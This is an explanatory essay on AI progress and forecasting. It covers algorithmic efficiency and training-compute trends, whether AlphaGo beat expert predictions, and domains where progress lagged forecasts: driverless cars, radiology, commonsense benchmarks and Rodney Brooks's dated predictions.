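GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. Each pass through the photographs took about 2.6 times as many operations, but the network needed one eleventh as many passes. ShuffleNet (2017) needed 21 times less compute than AlexNet, and EfficientNet (2019) needed 44 times less. The compute required therefore halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have reduced the cost of the same training by a factor of about 11 over the seven years.

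Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain to several inventions, including batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers to make training more stable, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. They did not test each invention separately across all the networks, and their account relies partly on what the inventors claimed.

The 44-fold gain depends on details of the test. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold. Changing how quickly the software adjusted the weights often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks by two to four times. But with a more demanding accuracy target, the computing needed for training fell at almost the same rate, halving every 17 months, and for translation it fell much faster, by a factor of 61 in three years. Researchers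 had spent heavily and made obvious progress on all of these tasks, so the average rate across AI may well have been lower.

The figure of 44 may also be too low, because the measurement starts with AlexNet and leaves out any compute that AlexNet itself saved. Matching AlexNet's performance with the hand-designed vision systems of 2011 might have taken an enormous amount of compute or been impossible. Hernandez and Brown argue that the largest algorithmic gains often come before any system has reached a new level of performance, when there is no earlier result to compare with.

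They also multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by OpenAI's factor of 300,000 to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute", meaning how much more computation the methods of 2012 would have needed to match the largest systems of 2018. They call this estimate more speculative than their other results. It combines efficiency gains from image recognition with compute growth driven by Go programs, so it does not describe either field.

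A halving every 16 months is fast but not exceptional, since some optimisation software in Grace's report had improved even faster. Training compute, by contrast, went from doubling about every two years to doubling several times a year, so its growth is the clearer break with the past. Algorithms still mattered, because extra compute is useful only with a method that keeps improving as it gets more. The adoption of neural networks, which the efficiency figures don't include, gave researchers such a method.

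### What researchers believed in 2016

In the 2016 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers to estimate how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade with less of one input. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording of the questions and the median answers. Each person got three of the five questions at random, so only 59 to 71 people answered each one.

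| Imagined change over the decade | Median reduction in progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% |
| Half as much effort to enlarge and share datasets | 40% |
| Half as much funding | 40% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Hardware costs falling 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% |

The answers add up to 210%, so they cannot be separate shares of the total. Funding, for instance, pays for researchers and hardware. The typical respondent seems to have expected diminishing returns from researcher effort, since they thought half the effort would still have produced 70% of the progress.

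The answers for hardware and algorithms are equal, and close to the upper end of Grace's range. The two questions are fairly comparable, since a 5-fold fall in cost is about half of a 20-fold fall on a logarithmic scale, so both questions roughly halve the improvement in one input. But the wording may have affected the answers. The hardware question gave both 75% and 20% as example answers, whereas the data, funding and algorithm questions gave only 20%.

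The survey also asked about the price of hardware, but after 2012 the amount people bought changed more than the price did. A 20-fold fall in price over ten years, at a steady rate, is only about 4.5-fold over five. The answers are best read as informed opinion about the decade to 2016, not as measurements of what changed in 2012.

### A one-time gain or a lasting trend

The fast growth in compute could have been a one-time gain. Training AlexNet took two gaming GPUs less than a week, and cost far less than a well-funded laboratory could afford. A field that starts by spending so little can increase its spending thousands of times within a few years, but it cannot do so again once its largest projects strain the budgets of the richest companies. A laboratory can also switch to GPUs only once. On this view, anyone who extrapolated the 2012–2017 trend would have been badly wrong.

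Two months after OpenAI's estimate appeared, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this rate would become unaffordable. A simple calculation supports this. If the hardware for the largest run cost $5 million in 2018 and computing power per dollar doubled every two years, spending would have to rise about eightfold a year to keep doubling compute every 3.4 months. It would pass $1 trillion, OpenAI's figure for the world's annual hardware budget, in about six years.

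OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit growth, but thought the trend could continue for several more years. Start-ups were developing chips specifically for AI, and companies were already buying large numbers of chips to run finished systems and could use the same chips for training.

At first, the sceptics seemed to be right. Sevilla and colleagues cite Lyzhov (2021), who found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive system of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. Lohn and Musser (2022) concluded that the growth in compute was unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun. Sevilla and colleagues suggested possible reasons for slower growth among the largest systems, including a global chip shortage, limited budgets, and the difficulty of dividing one network among thousands of chips.

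The slowdown did not last. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of charts that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year.

A longer comparison gives a similar rate. The largest training run of known size in Epoch AI's data, for the language model Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a billion times AlexNet's total, or one doubling roughly every five months for almost 13 years. The increase would have been only about 85-fold at the old pace of one doubling every two years, and about 40-trillion-fold at OpenAI's rate of one every 3.4 months.

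The rapid growth in training compute from 2012 to 2017 was therefore partly a one-time gain, but growth never returned to the old rate. The compute used in the largest known training run grew more than 3,000-fold between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, while Moore's law would have given about 15-fold. A forecaster in 2018 who extended OpenAI's trend line for seven years would have overestimated the growth by a factor of several thousand or more.

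People still argue about whether this growth is affordable, because it continues to depend mostly on spending. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training rises 3.5 times a year, while the performance that a dollar buys has risen by about 1.5 times a year since 2023. Anthropic, a leading AI company, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If training costs kept rising 3.5 times a year for five more years, the largest runs would cost more than 500 times as much.

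Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. The supply of new chips is also growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023.

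The largest runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while by taking a bigger share of it. Epoch AI tentatively expects OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their shares over the next few years, after which continued growth "would require an economic transformation". Its charts present a more optimistic medium-term outlook, in which current trends are likely to continue through 2030.

The size of the final training run has become a less reliable guide to how much compute goes into a new system. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused more on training after the initial stage. GPT-5's development probably took more compute in total when experiments are included.

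## Did AlphaGo arrive ten years early?

In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a head start. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. DeepMind and many news reports said that experts had expected such a result to take at least another ten years. One leading Go programmer had guessed about ten years, but others who had considered the question expected it much sooner.

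### Why Go was hard for computers

A chess program looks ahead by listing its possible moves, the replies to each and the replies to those. It then scores the positions it reaches, mostly by adding up the value of the pieces. With b possible moves at each turn and d turns in a game, there are about bᵈ possible sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, which gives more than 10¹²³ sequences. For Go it uses 250 and 150, which gives more than 10³⁵⁹.

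No program can search every chess game either, so the number of possible games does not fully explain why Go was harder. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) thought the bigger problem was scoring a position. A queen is worth more than a pawn almost anywhere on the board, but all Go stones are alike. A stone's value depends on the stones around it and on whether the opponent will capture it, perhaps a hundred moves later.

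Around 2005, programmers developed Monte Carlo tree search, which avoids the need to score positions. The program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, records the winner, and repeats this many thousands of times. If random play leads to a win 73% of the time after move A and only 54% after move B, A is probably better. The program then runs more of its simulations on the promising moves and the likely replies to them.

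Go programs improved quickly with this method. Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu, the weakest, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that the top ranks seem to be closer together than the lower ones. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and one stone makes up for roughly one amateur rank.

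The first programs to hold a low dan rank on KGS, a popular online Go server, appeared in 2009, according to *Computer Go*, a history of the field. A program called Zen reached 5 dan there in 2011, in games with 15 seconds per move. In 2013 another program, Crazy Stone, beat a 9-dan professional after starting with four extra stones. Schaeffer and his co-authors, who had written a strong Go program, reported in July 2014 that progress had slowed over the previous few years. They believed programs would "eventually" match the best human players, but gave no date.

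### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. The DeepMind team first trained a policy network, which gives every legal move in a position a probability. They used 30 million positions from games on KGS and trained the network to predict the move the human player made. On games it had not seen, it predicted the right move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other research group. The team also trained a much simpler predictor that was right only 24.2% of the time but ran about 1,500 times faster.

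The policy network had learned to predict human moves, so the team next trained a copy to win by having it play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

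A third network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. The team's first attempt failed because neighbouring positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

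During a game, AlphaGo combines the networks by simulating many lines of play from the current position. At each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest total of two terms, which in simplified form are:

average result so far + c × (probability from the policy network) ÷ (1 + number of earlier visits)

Results run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1, the policy network gives move A a probability of 0.50 and move B 0.10, and both moves' average results start at 0. The search tries A first. After eight visits with an average result of 0.04, A's total is 0.04 + 0.50 ÷ 9, or about 0.096. B's total is still 0.10, so the search now tries B. The policy network determines where the search begins, but a move with poor results gradually loses its initial advantage.

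When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network estimates the result, and the fast predictor plays the game to its end. If the estimate is 0.2 and the quick game ends in a win, which counts as 1, the average is (0.2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.6. AlphaGo includes this value in the running average for each move that led to the position. When time runs out, it plays the move it has visited most often. Versions that used both evaluations won at least 95% of their games against versions that used only one.

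The search worked better with the original policy network, trained on human games, than with the stronger one from self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one.

 

### The matches

AlphaGo, running on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen when those programs started with four extra stones. A larger version, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, beat the single-machine version 77% of the time.

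The larger version of AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, from 5 to 9 October 2015 and won all five formal games. Brundage points out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that Fan won two of five informal games, which allowed less time per move. Fan was a 2-dan professional, well below the world's best.

Lee Sedol said in January 2016 that he was confident he could win. DeepMind had spent the months since October improving the program, and in March AlphaGo won the match 4–1. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world.

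In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke. Grace uses this result to date superhuman play to 2017. She reasons that if the earlier version could have beaten Ke in more than 11% of games, the new one should beat him more than half the time. AlphaGo Zero reached this level without human examples, but the feat in the 2016 survey was harder, because the program may practise on only as many games as a human player does.

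### Where the ten years came from

The Nature paper describes the defeat of a professional as "previously thought to be at least a decade away" and cites three works, including one by Jonathan Schaeffer from 2000 and one by Martin Müller from 2002. A forecast of "at least a decade" from either year would have been compatible with success in 2015, so neither work can show that AlphaGo was early. Schaeffer and Müller returned to the subject in *Go-bot, go*, which gives no date.

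The third work is a 2014 article in Wired by Alan Levinovitz. It quotes Rémi Coulom, the designer of Crazy Stone and a pioneer of Monte Carlo tree search, who thought a computer might need ten years to win without a head start, but added that he did not like making predictions. Big Think's summary of the article attributed the prediction to "Experts" and changed it to at least ten more years. After the match with Fan, Silver and Hassabis (2016) also wrote in *AlphaGo* that experts had predicted at least another ten years, and Elon Musk attributed a similar view to "many experts in the field". People seem to have turned one programmer's hesitant guess into a minimum that experts agreed on.

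The sources also differ on which feat was thought to be ten years away. In the Nature paper, it is beating a professional, while for Silver and Hassabis it is beating one of the world's elite. AlphaGo's win over Fan met only the easier standard.

Like Coulom, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a long wait. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. His arithmetic is doubtful. Crazy Stone had already beaten a 9-dan professional with four extra stones. An amateur rank is worth about one stone, so at one amateur rank a year, that gap would close in about four years. A decade makes more sense if each professional rank also takes a year, but professional ranks are closer together in strength.

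In 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made a much longer forecast. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," he told the *New York Times*, "maybe even longer". Later reports have mistakenly credited AI experts with this view.

### Forecasts that were closer

Before the match with Lee, Miles Brundage published a reply to the claim. He knew of no rigorous attempt to survey experts on when computers would master Go. Well before DeepMind announced its first win, he and others had said publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic. Alex Champandard, who worked on AI for games, said that specialists at a gathering about a year earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

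Brundage also reports two forecasts. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years. At a conference in early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Expected date | Timing of the win over Lee in 2016 |
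|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | Perhaps 2097 or later | About 80 years early |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | One year late |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 | About eight years early |
| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | About 2024 | About eight years early |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | By 2020 | Within his limit |

AlphaGo was therefore very early by some forecasts and on time or slightly late by others. The evidence for Bowling's forecast is weaker than the evidence for the printed ones, because Brundage reported the conversation only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan. None of the five forecasts gives a probability for each date, so they do not show how surprised each forecaster should have been.

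We also cannot infer what most specialists believed from five forecasts that later writers happened to remember. But the forecasts show that informed people disagreed, which the phrase "experts predicted ten years" leaves out.

### Playing strength compared with the trend

Neural networks were already improving Go programs before the public heard of AlphaGo. At Facebook, one or two people had built darkforest, whose best version gained two or three dan within a few months and reached a steady 5 dan on KGS. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range in January 2016, reportedly because its programmers had added neural networks. Brundage argues that a fair comparison should include these programs, which the chart in the Nature paper leaves out, though he accepts that they would narrow AlphaGo's lead only slightly.

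The handicap games give a rough measure of that lead. AlphaGo on one machine gave Crazy Stone four stones and still won 77% of the time. Silver and his colleagues equate a 79% chance of winning with a lead of about one amateur dan, so the four stones and the win rate together imply a lead of about five dan. The larger version was nearly one dan stronger, bringing the lead to about six. At Bostrom's rate of one dan a year, that is about six years of progress at once. If the rival programs represent the state of the art a year earlier, AlphaGo was about five years ahead of the trend.

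This estimate may be too high, because games between programs can exaggerate differences in strength. Crazy Stone had beaten a 9-dan professional with a four-stone head start. If AlphaGo could give Crazy Stone the same head start and usually win, it should have been stronger than that professional even when running on one machine. Yet Fan, a 2-dan professional, won two informal games against the larger version.

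Results against human players suggest a smaller jump. *Computer Go* records a program beating a professional with seven extra stones in 2010, and Crazy Stone beat another with four in 2013. A straight line through those two results falls by one stone a year and reaches zero in 2017, which would make the win over Lee about a year early. However, the professionals differed in strength, and each result is a single game.

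Other programs stayed fairly close to that line. According to computer-go.info, which lists games between people and programs, Zen beat two 6-dan professionals in mid-2016 with a two-stone head start. Crazy Stone lost an even game to a 3-dan professional in June 2016. Without AlphaGo, a program might have reached professional level within a few years. But by 2016 other programmers could read DeepMind's paper, so their progress is not independent evidence of what would have happened without AlphaGo.

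AlphaGo looks much earlier than expected when measured against a slower trend. Zen improved from 5 dan in 2011 to about 7 dan in January 2016, less than half a dan a year. At that pace, a lead of even five dan represents more than ten years of progress. Brundage also noticed the slowdown, and thought Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated his calculation in early 2015. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule". That is a reasonable middle estimate, but AlphaGo could be anywhere from about one year to more than ten years early, depending on which results define the trend.

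### Playing strength compared with hardware

AlphaGo also ran on far more hardware than its rivals. DeepMind tested versions of different sizes at two seconds per move. The smallest used 48 CPUs and one GPU and had an Elo rating of about 2,200. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs and had a rating well over 3,000. Hardware alone accounted for this difference of more than 800 points, which is equivalent to at least three and a half amateur dan.

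Crazy Stone used no GPUs and slightly fewer CPUs than the smallest version of AlphaGo. Brundage estimates that this version would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen. By this comparison, most of the jump disappears, and AlphaGo was at most a year or two ahead of the trend for its hardware.

The comparison is imperfect. A GPU does neural network arithmetic much faster than a CPU, so even the smallest AlphaGo had an advantage. AlphaGo also used networks that DeepMind had already trained at great expense, and the count of chips used during play doesn't include that training.

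On the other hand, nobody had shown that Crazy Stone would gain 800 points from 280 GPUs, and a method that turns more hardware into better play is itself an advance. The policy network also won 85% of its games against Pachi without any search, which is further evidence of better software. Brundage acknowledged that AlphaGo probably improved somewhat on older programs at equal hardware, and wanted someone to test those programs on a larger cluster.

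Using the same data, he extended the relationship between GPUs and Elo to about five minutes of thinking per move and projected a rating near 3,500, roughly Lee's level. Since DeepMind was also improving the software, he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning. AlphaGo did win, but the match did not test the hardware projection alone, because the program had changed since October.

Hardware explains much of AlphaGo's strength, but the win was still just as early for someone who only wanted to know when a computer would beat a champion. To get the date right, a forecaster in 2014 also had to foresee that a rich company would put 15 to 20 people and hundreds of GPUs on a problem that small teams had worked on before. The specialists at Champandard's gathering had seen that possibility.

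### Was AlphaGo a discontinuity?

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts, the group behind the 2016 survey, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. The group measured each jump by how many years early it came relative to the previous trend. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The group recorded only jumps of more than ten years.

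The investigation's 21 completed case studies don't include Go, so they don't support a conclusion about AlphaGo, but its method can be applied roughly. If the earlier trend was one dan a year, a gain of six dan in one year is a five-year discontinuity, too small to count. If the trend was half a dan a year, the same gain is an eleven-year discontinuity, just above the threshold.

The related cases that AI Impacts did complete show no large jump. AlexNet's error rate in the 2012 ImageNet contest was less than ten years ahead of the trend, though that trend was based on only two years of results. *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, put chess programs four years ahead of the trend.

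People who agree on the facts about AlphaGo still disagree about how to interpret them. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google’s Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016) quotes Bostrom calling the underlying technology "very much continuous" with several years of earlier work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, agrees that AlphaGo contained little new technology. But he argues, in a passage reproduced in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that it still "broke trends on Go performance", and that small technical steps can therefore produce large jumps in ability.

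The two claims are compatible, because one is about the ingredients and the other is about the result. Yudkowsky's claim depends on how steep the earlier trend was and on whether the extra hardware counts as part of the jump. Over a longer period, progress in Go looks gradual. Grace finds that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to surpassing the best players. Reaching strong amateur level took most of that time, and AlphaGo covered the rest within months.

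## Where was progress slower than predicted?

Some confident predictions of fast progress from the mid-2010s failed, although AlphaGo arrived years before some experts expected it. In 2016 carmakers promised driverless cars by 2021, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped create the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, thought software would outdo radiologists within five or ten years. Programs also did badly in 2016 on two public tests of language and common sense, though other programs passed very similar tests in 2019.

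### Driverless cars

On 16 August 2016, Ford announced that it intended to deliver a "high-volume, fully autonomous vehicle for ride sharing in 2021", according to its press release (reproduced in Electrek, 2016). The car would have no steering wheel or pedals, and sales to consumers would come later, Durbin reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (2016). Ford was aiming for level 4 autonomy, which means the car never needs a person to take over within a set area and range of weather. BMW and Volvo also planned driverless cars by 2021, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*.

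All three companies missed the date. By the start of 2026, only Cruise, Waymo and Zoox had run taxis in the United States with no staff on board, as roboticist and iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks noted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). He also tracks 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he says none has come true. His count may be harsh, because he does not count a taxi as driverless if remote staff sometimes help it.

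Driverless taxis eventually became a large service. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, a year after suspending it over an accident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with Waymo service in September, and by December it was in 15 markets. In California, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, though its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, as Hubbard reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

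How late driverless taxis were depends on what counts as meeting the target. By 2023, about two years after Ford's target date, anyone with the right app could take one in part of San Francisco. Large-scale service took another two or three years, and Ford never delivered its car.

Company targets are weak evidence of what engineers believed, because carmakers have commercial reasons to sound confident, and Ford gave no probability. But the companies also invested in their plans. Ford put $75 million into a maker of laser sensors, and General Motors put $500 million into the ride-hailing company Lyft as part of its driverless project.

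### Radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that "in five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". In Data Skeptic's version of the quotation, he then added that it might be ten years, a period that ended in 2026. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, found the argument compelling and recalls that neither of the two well-known AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

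Gans separates Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists from his forecast that software would take over the diagnosis of images. The advice was clearly bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an economist's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Specialist training usually takes five or six years, so a doctor who ignored Hinton and started in 2016 would have finished around 2022 and had plenty of jobs to choose from.

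Employment is a weaker test of the forecast, because hospitals could hire more radiologists even if software read scans better than they did. Software does read some scans well, but most models detect only a single finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan, according to research by Deena Mousa that Gans discusses. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work, and many conditions have too few reliably labelled images to train a model. On this account, the forecast had not come true by 2025 either.

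Hinton conceded part of this in May 2025, telling the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of one of his talks, reports that he admitted being off by a factor of about three, which would move the five-year date from 2021 to about 2031.

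Part of the forecast holds up if it meant only that software would take over reading the images. But the advice is then harder to defend, because hospitals would still have needed people trained for the rest of the job.

Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. Because their job looked unusually exposed to AI and has survived, he thinks people should be more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. This inference holds only if the software was good enough to threaten the job. If most of it could look for just one finding at a time, radiologists have not yet faced the competition Hinton had in mind.

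### Two tests that programs failed in 2016

The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", a reader sees at once that "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. Computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such pairs around 2010 as a test of understanding, because choosing correctly seems to require knowing something about objects and containers. A program that guesses gets about 50%. Simple rules, such as always choosing the nearest noun, do no better, because the test uses one randomly picked sentence from each pair. People get about 95%.

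The only public contest for the Winograd Schema Challenge took place in 2016. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six programs tried 60 pronoun problems taken from published writing, and the best scored 58%. Winning the $25,000 prize required 90%, according to *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022). Most entries contained only the knowledge needed for the examples already published, so they did no better than chance on new ones.

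No program did better than chance on the original collection of schemas until 2018, when one scored 57.1%, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). In May 2019 a program by Kocijan reached 72.5% on 273 sentences from that collection, and by November another group had reached 90.1%.

Both programs used a pretrained language model, a neural network trained to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large amount of text. One way to use such a model is to replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and see which sentence the model rates as more probable. Researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on problems like those in the test.

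Progress on the science test was similar. From October 2015 to February 2016, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle ran a contest in which programs answered multiple-choice questions written for American 13- and 14-year-olds. The correct answer to a question about how a city could encourage people to save energy was to lower bus and subway fares, which a program is unlikely to find by looking up a single fact. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports that 780 teams took part. Guessing would score 25%, and a simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%.

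The winner, Chaim Linhart, reached 59.31%. He combined 15 statistical models that used search results from textbooks, study guides and Wikipedia, along with clues such as the length of each answer. He estimated that the search results alone could give up to 55%. All three prize winners thought scores of 80% and above would require deeper reasoning with scientific knowledge.

In September 2019 the institute's own program, Aristo, scored more than 90% on questions for the same age group and more than 83% on questions for the final year of school (*From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, 2019). It too relied on recent language models. These scores are only loosely comparable with the contest's, because Aristo answered different questions, from New York State's exams, and skipped any with diagrams. It is also debatable whether Aristo succeeded through the deeper reasoning that the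 prize winners had in mind.

One method overcame the two tests within the same year, so they were probably measuring much the same obstacle. A forecaster in 2018 could easily have treated them as separate evidence that common sense was a long way off. The earlier scores were also little help in predicting this progress, since programs had only begun to beat chance on the original pronoun sentences in 2018.

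Some researchers had expected the pronoun test to be solved without much progress in understanding. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of its designers that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow problem. Kocijan and his co-authors, who include that designer, now think he was right. Later checks found that simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. For example, in a sentence about a tree falling on a house, a program can tell that the "it" being repaired is the roof because people often repair roofs but rarely trees. Kocijan's team also cites experiments in which scores fell significantly after researchers corrected for such clues and for overlap with the training text.

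The flaws can explain only part of the jump. Even if the 2019 program got all 37 of those sentences right, its accuracy on the rest was about 89%. Overlap with the training text is harder to rule out, because the sentences had been on the web for years. Kocijan and colleagues concluded in 2022 that common sense remained a major problem for AI, but their examples come from the systems of that time.

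### Rodney Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many readers thought him very pessimistic. In January 2026 he judged that the predictions had held up well but were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He reviewed them again in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settling seven more early.

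| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo came close by the end of 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | 15 markets |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can carry a parcel from a vehicle into a house | Not before 2025 | None, according to Brooks |
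| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None, according to Brooks |
| Conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context | Laboratory 2023, in use 2025 | Not achieved, according to Brooks |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |

Brooks's prediction about language models was partly luck. He had said only that something big would appear and that researchers had already published its main idea. "Attention Is All You Need," the paper behind today's language models, had come out in June 2017, but Brooks admits he did not know which idea would succeed.

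His clearest miss is his prediction of 2032 for a driverless taxi that can stop anywhere. At the start of 2025, he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He still claims the prediction was accurate, because remote staff help the cars and because the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. But in mid-2026 he decided to allow help from remote staff when judging his prediction about 50 cities. By that standard, the 2032 prediction avoids being a large error only because of the restrictions on where Waymo's cars stop.

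Brooks also underestimated Waymo's growth in 2026. He expected it to double from five cities to ten, and said it could not then grow fivefold to 50 in 2027. Instead it roughly tripled in 2026, to about 15 cities. Tripling again would bring it to about 45, so he will probably be right that it won't reach 50 in 2027, but by a much smaller margin than he expected.

Most of Brooks's predictions are also easier to get right than they look. All 18 in his table on cars either give an earliest date or rule the event out before 2050, and only one also gives a latest date. A "not before" prediction counts as correct even if the event never happens, so a forecaster can be right often just by expecting little progress. Brooks did risk being wrong in 2018, when executives were promising much earlier dates. But his record is better evidence that those executives were wrong than that he can predict when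 a technology will arrive.

### Why these predictions failed

In the two contests, a wrong answer did no harm, no regulator had to approve the programs, and being right 90% of the time counted as success. Driverless cars and radiology software face much stricter conditions. Four common explanations for their slower progress are rare situations, the difference between passing a test and doing a job, regulation, and physical hardware.

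Much of the trouble with self-driving cars comes from rare situations. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm what to do. Requests came in faster than staff could answer, and stationary cars blocked junctions. In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

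Self-driving cars provide about 1.5 million rides a month in California, so a fault that affects one ride in 100,000 occurs about 15 times a month. An average score hides such faults. The 2017 ImageNet winner got 2.25% of photographs wrong, which is excellent for sorting a photo library but would be disastrous for a car at a junction. Radiology has a similar problem because software needs many examples and rare conditions provide few.

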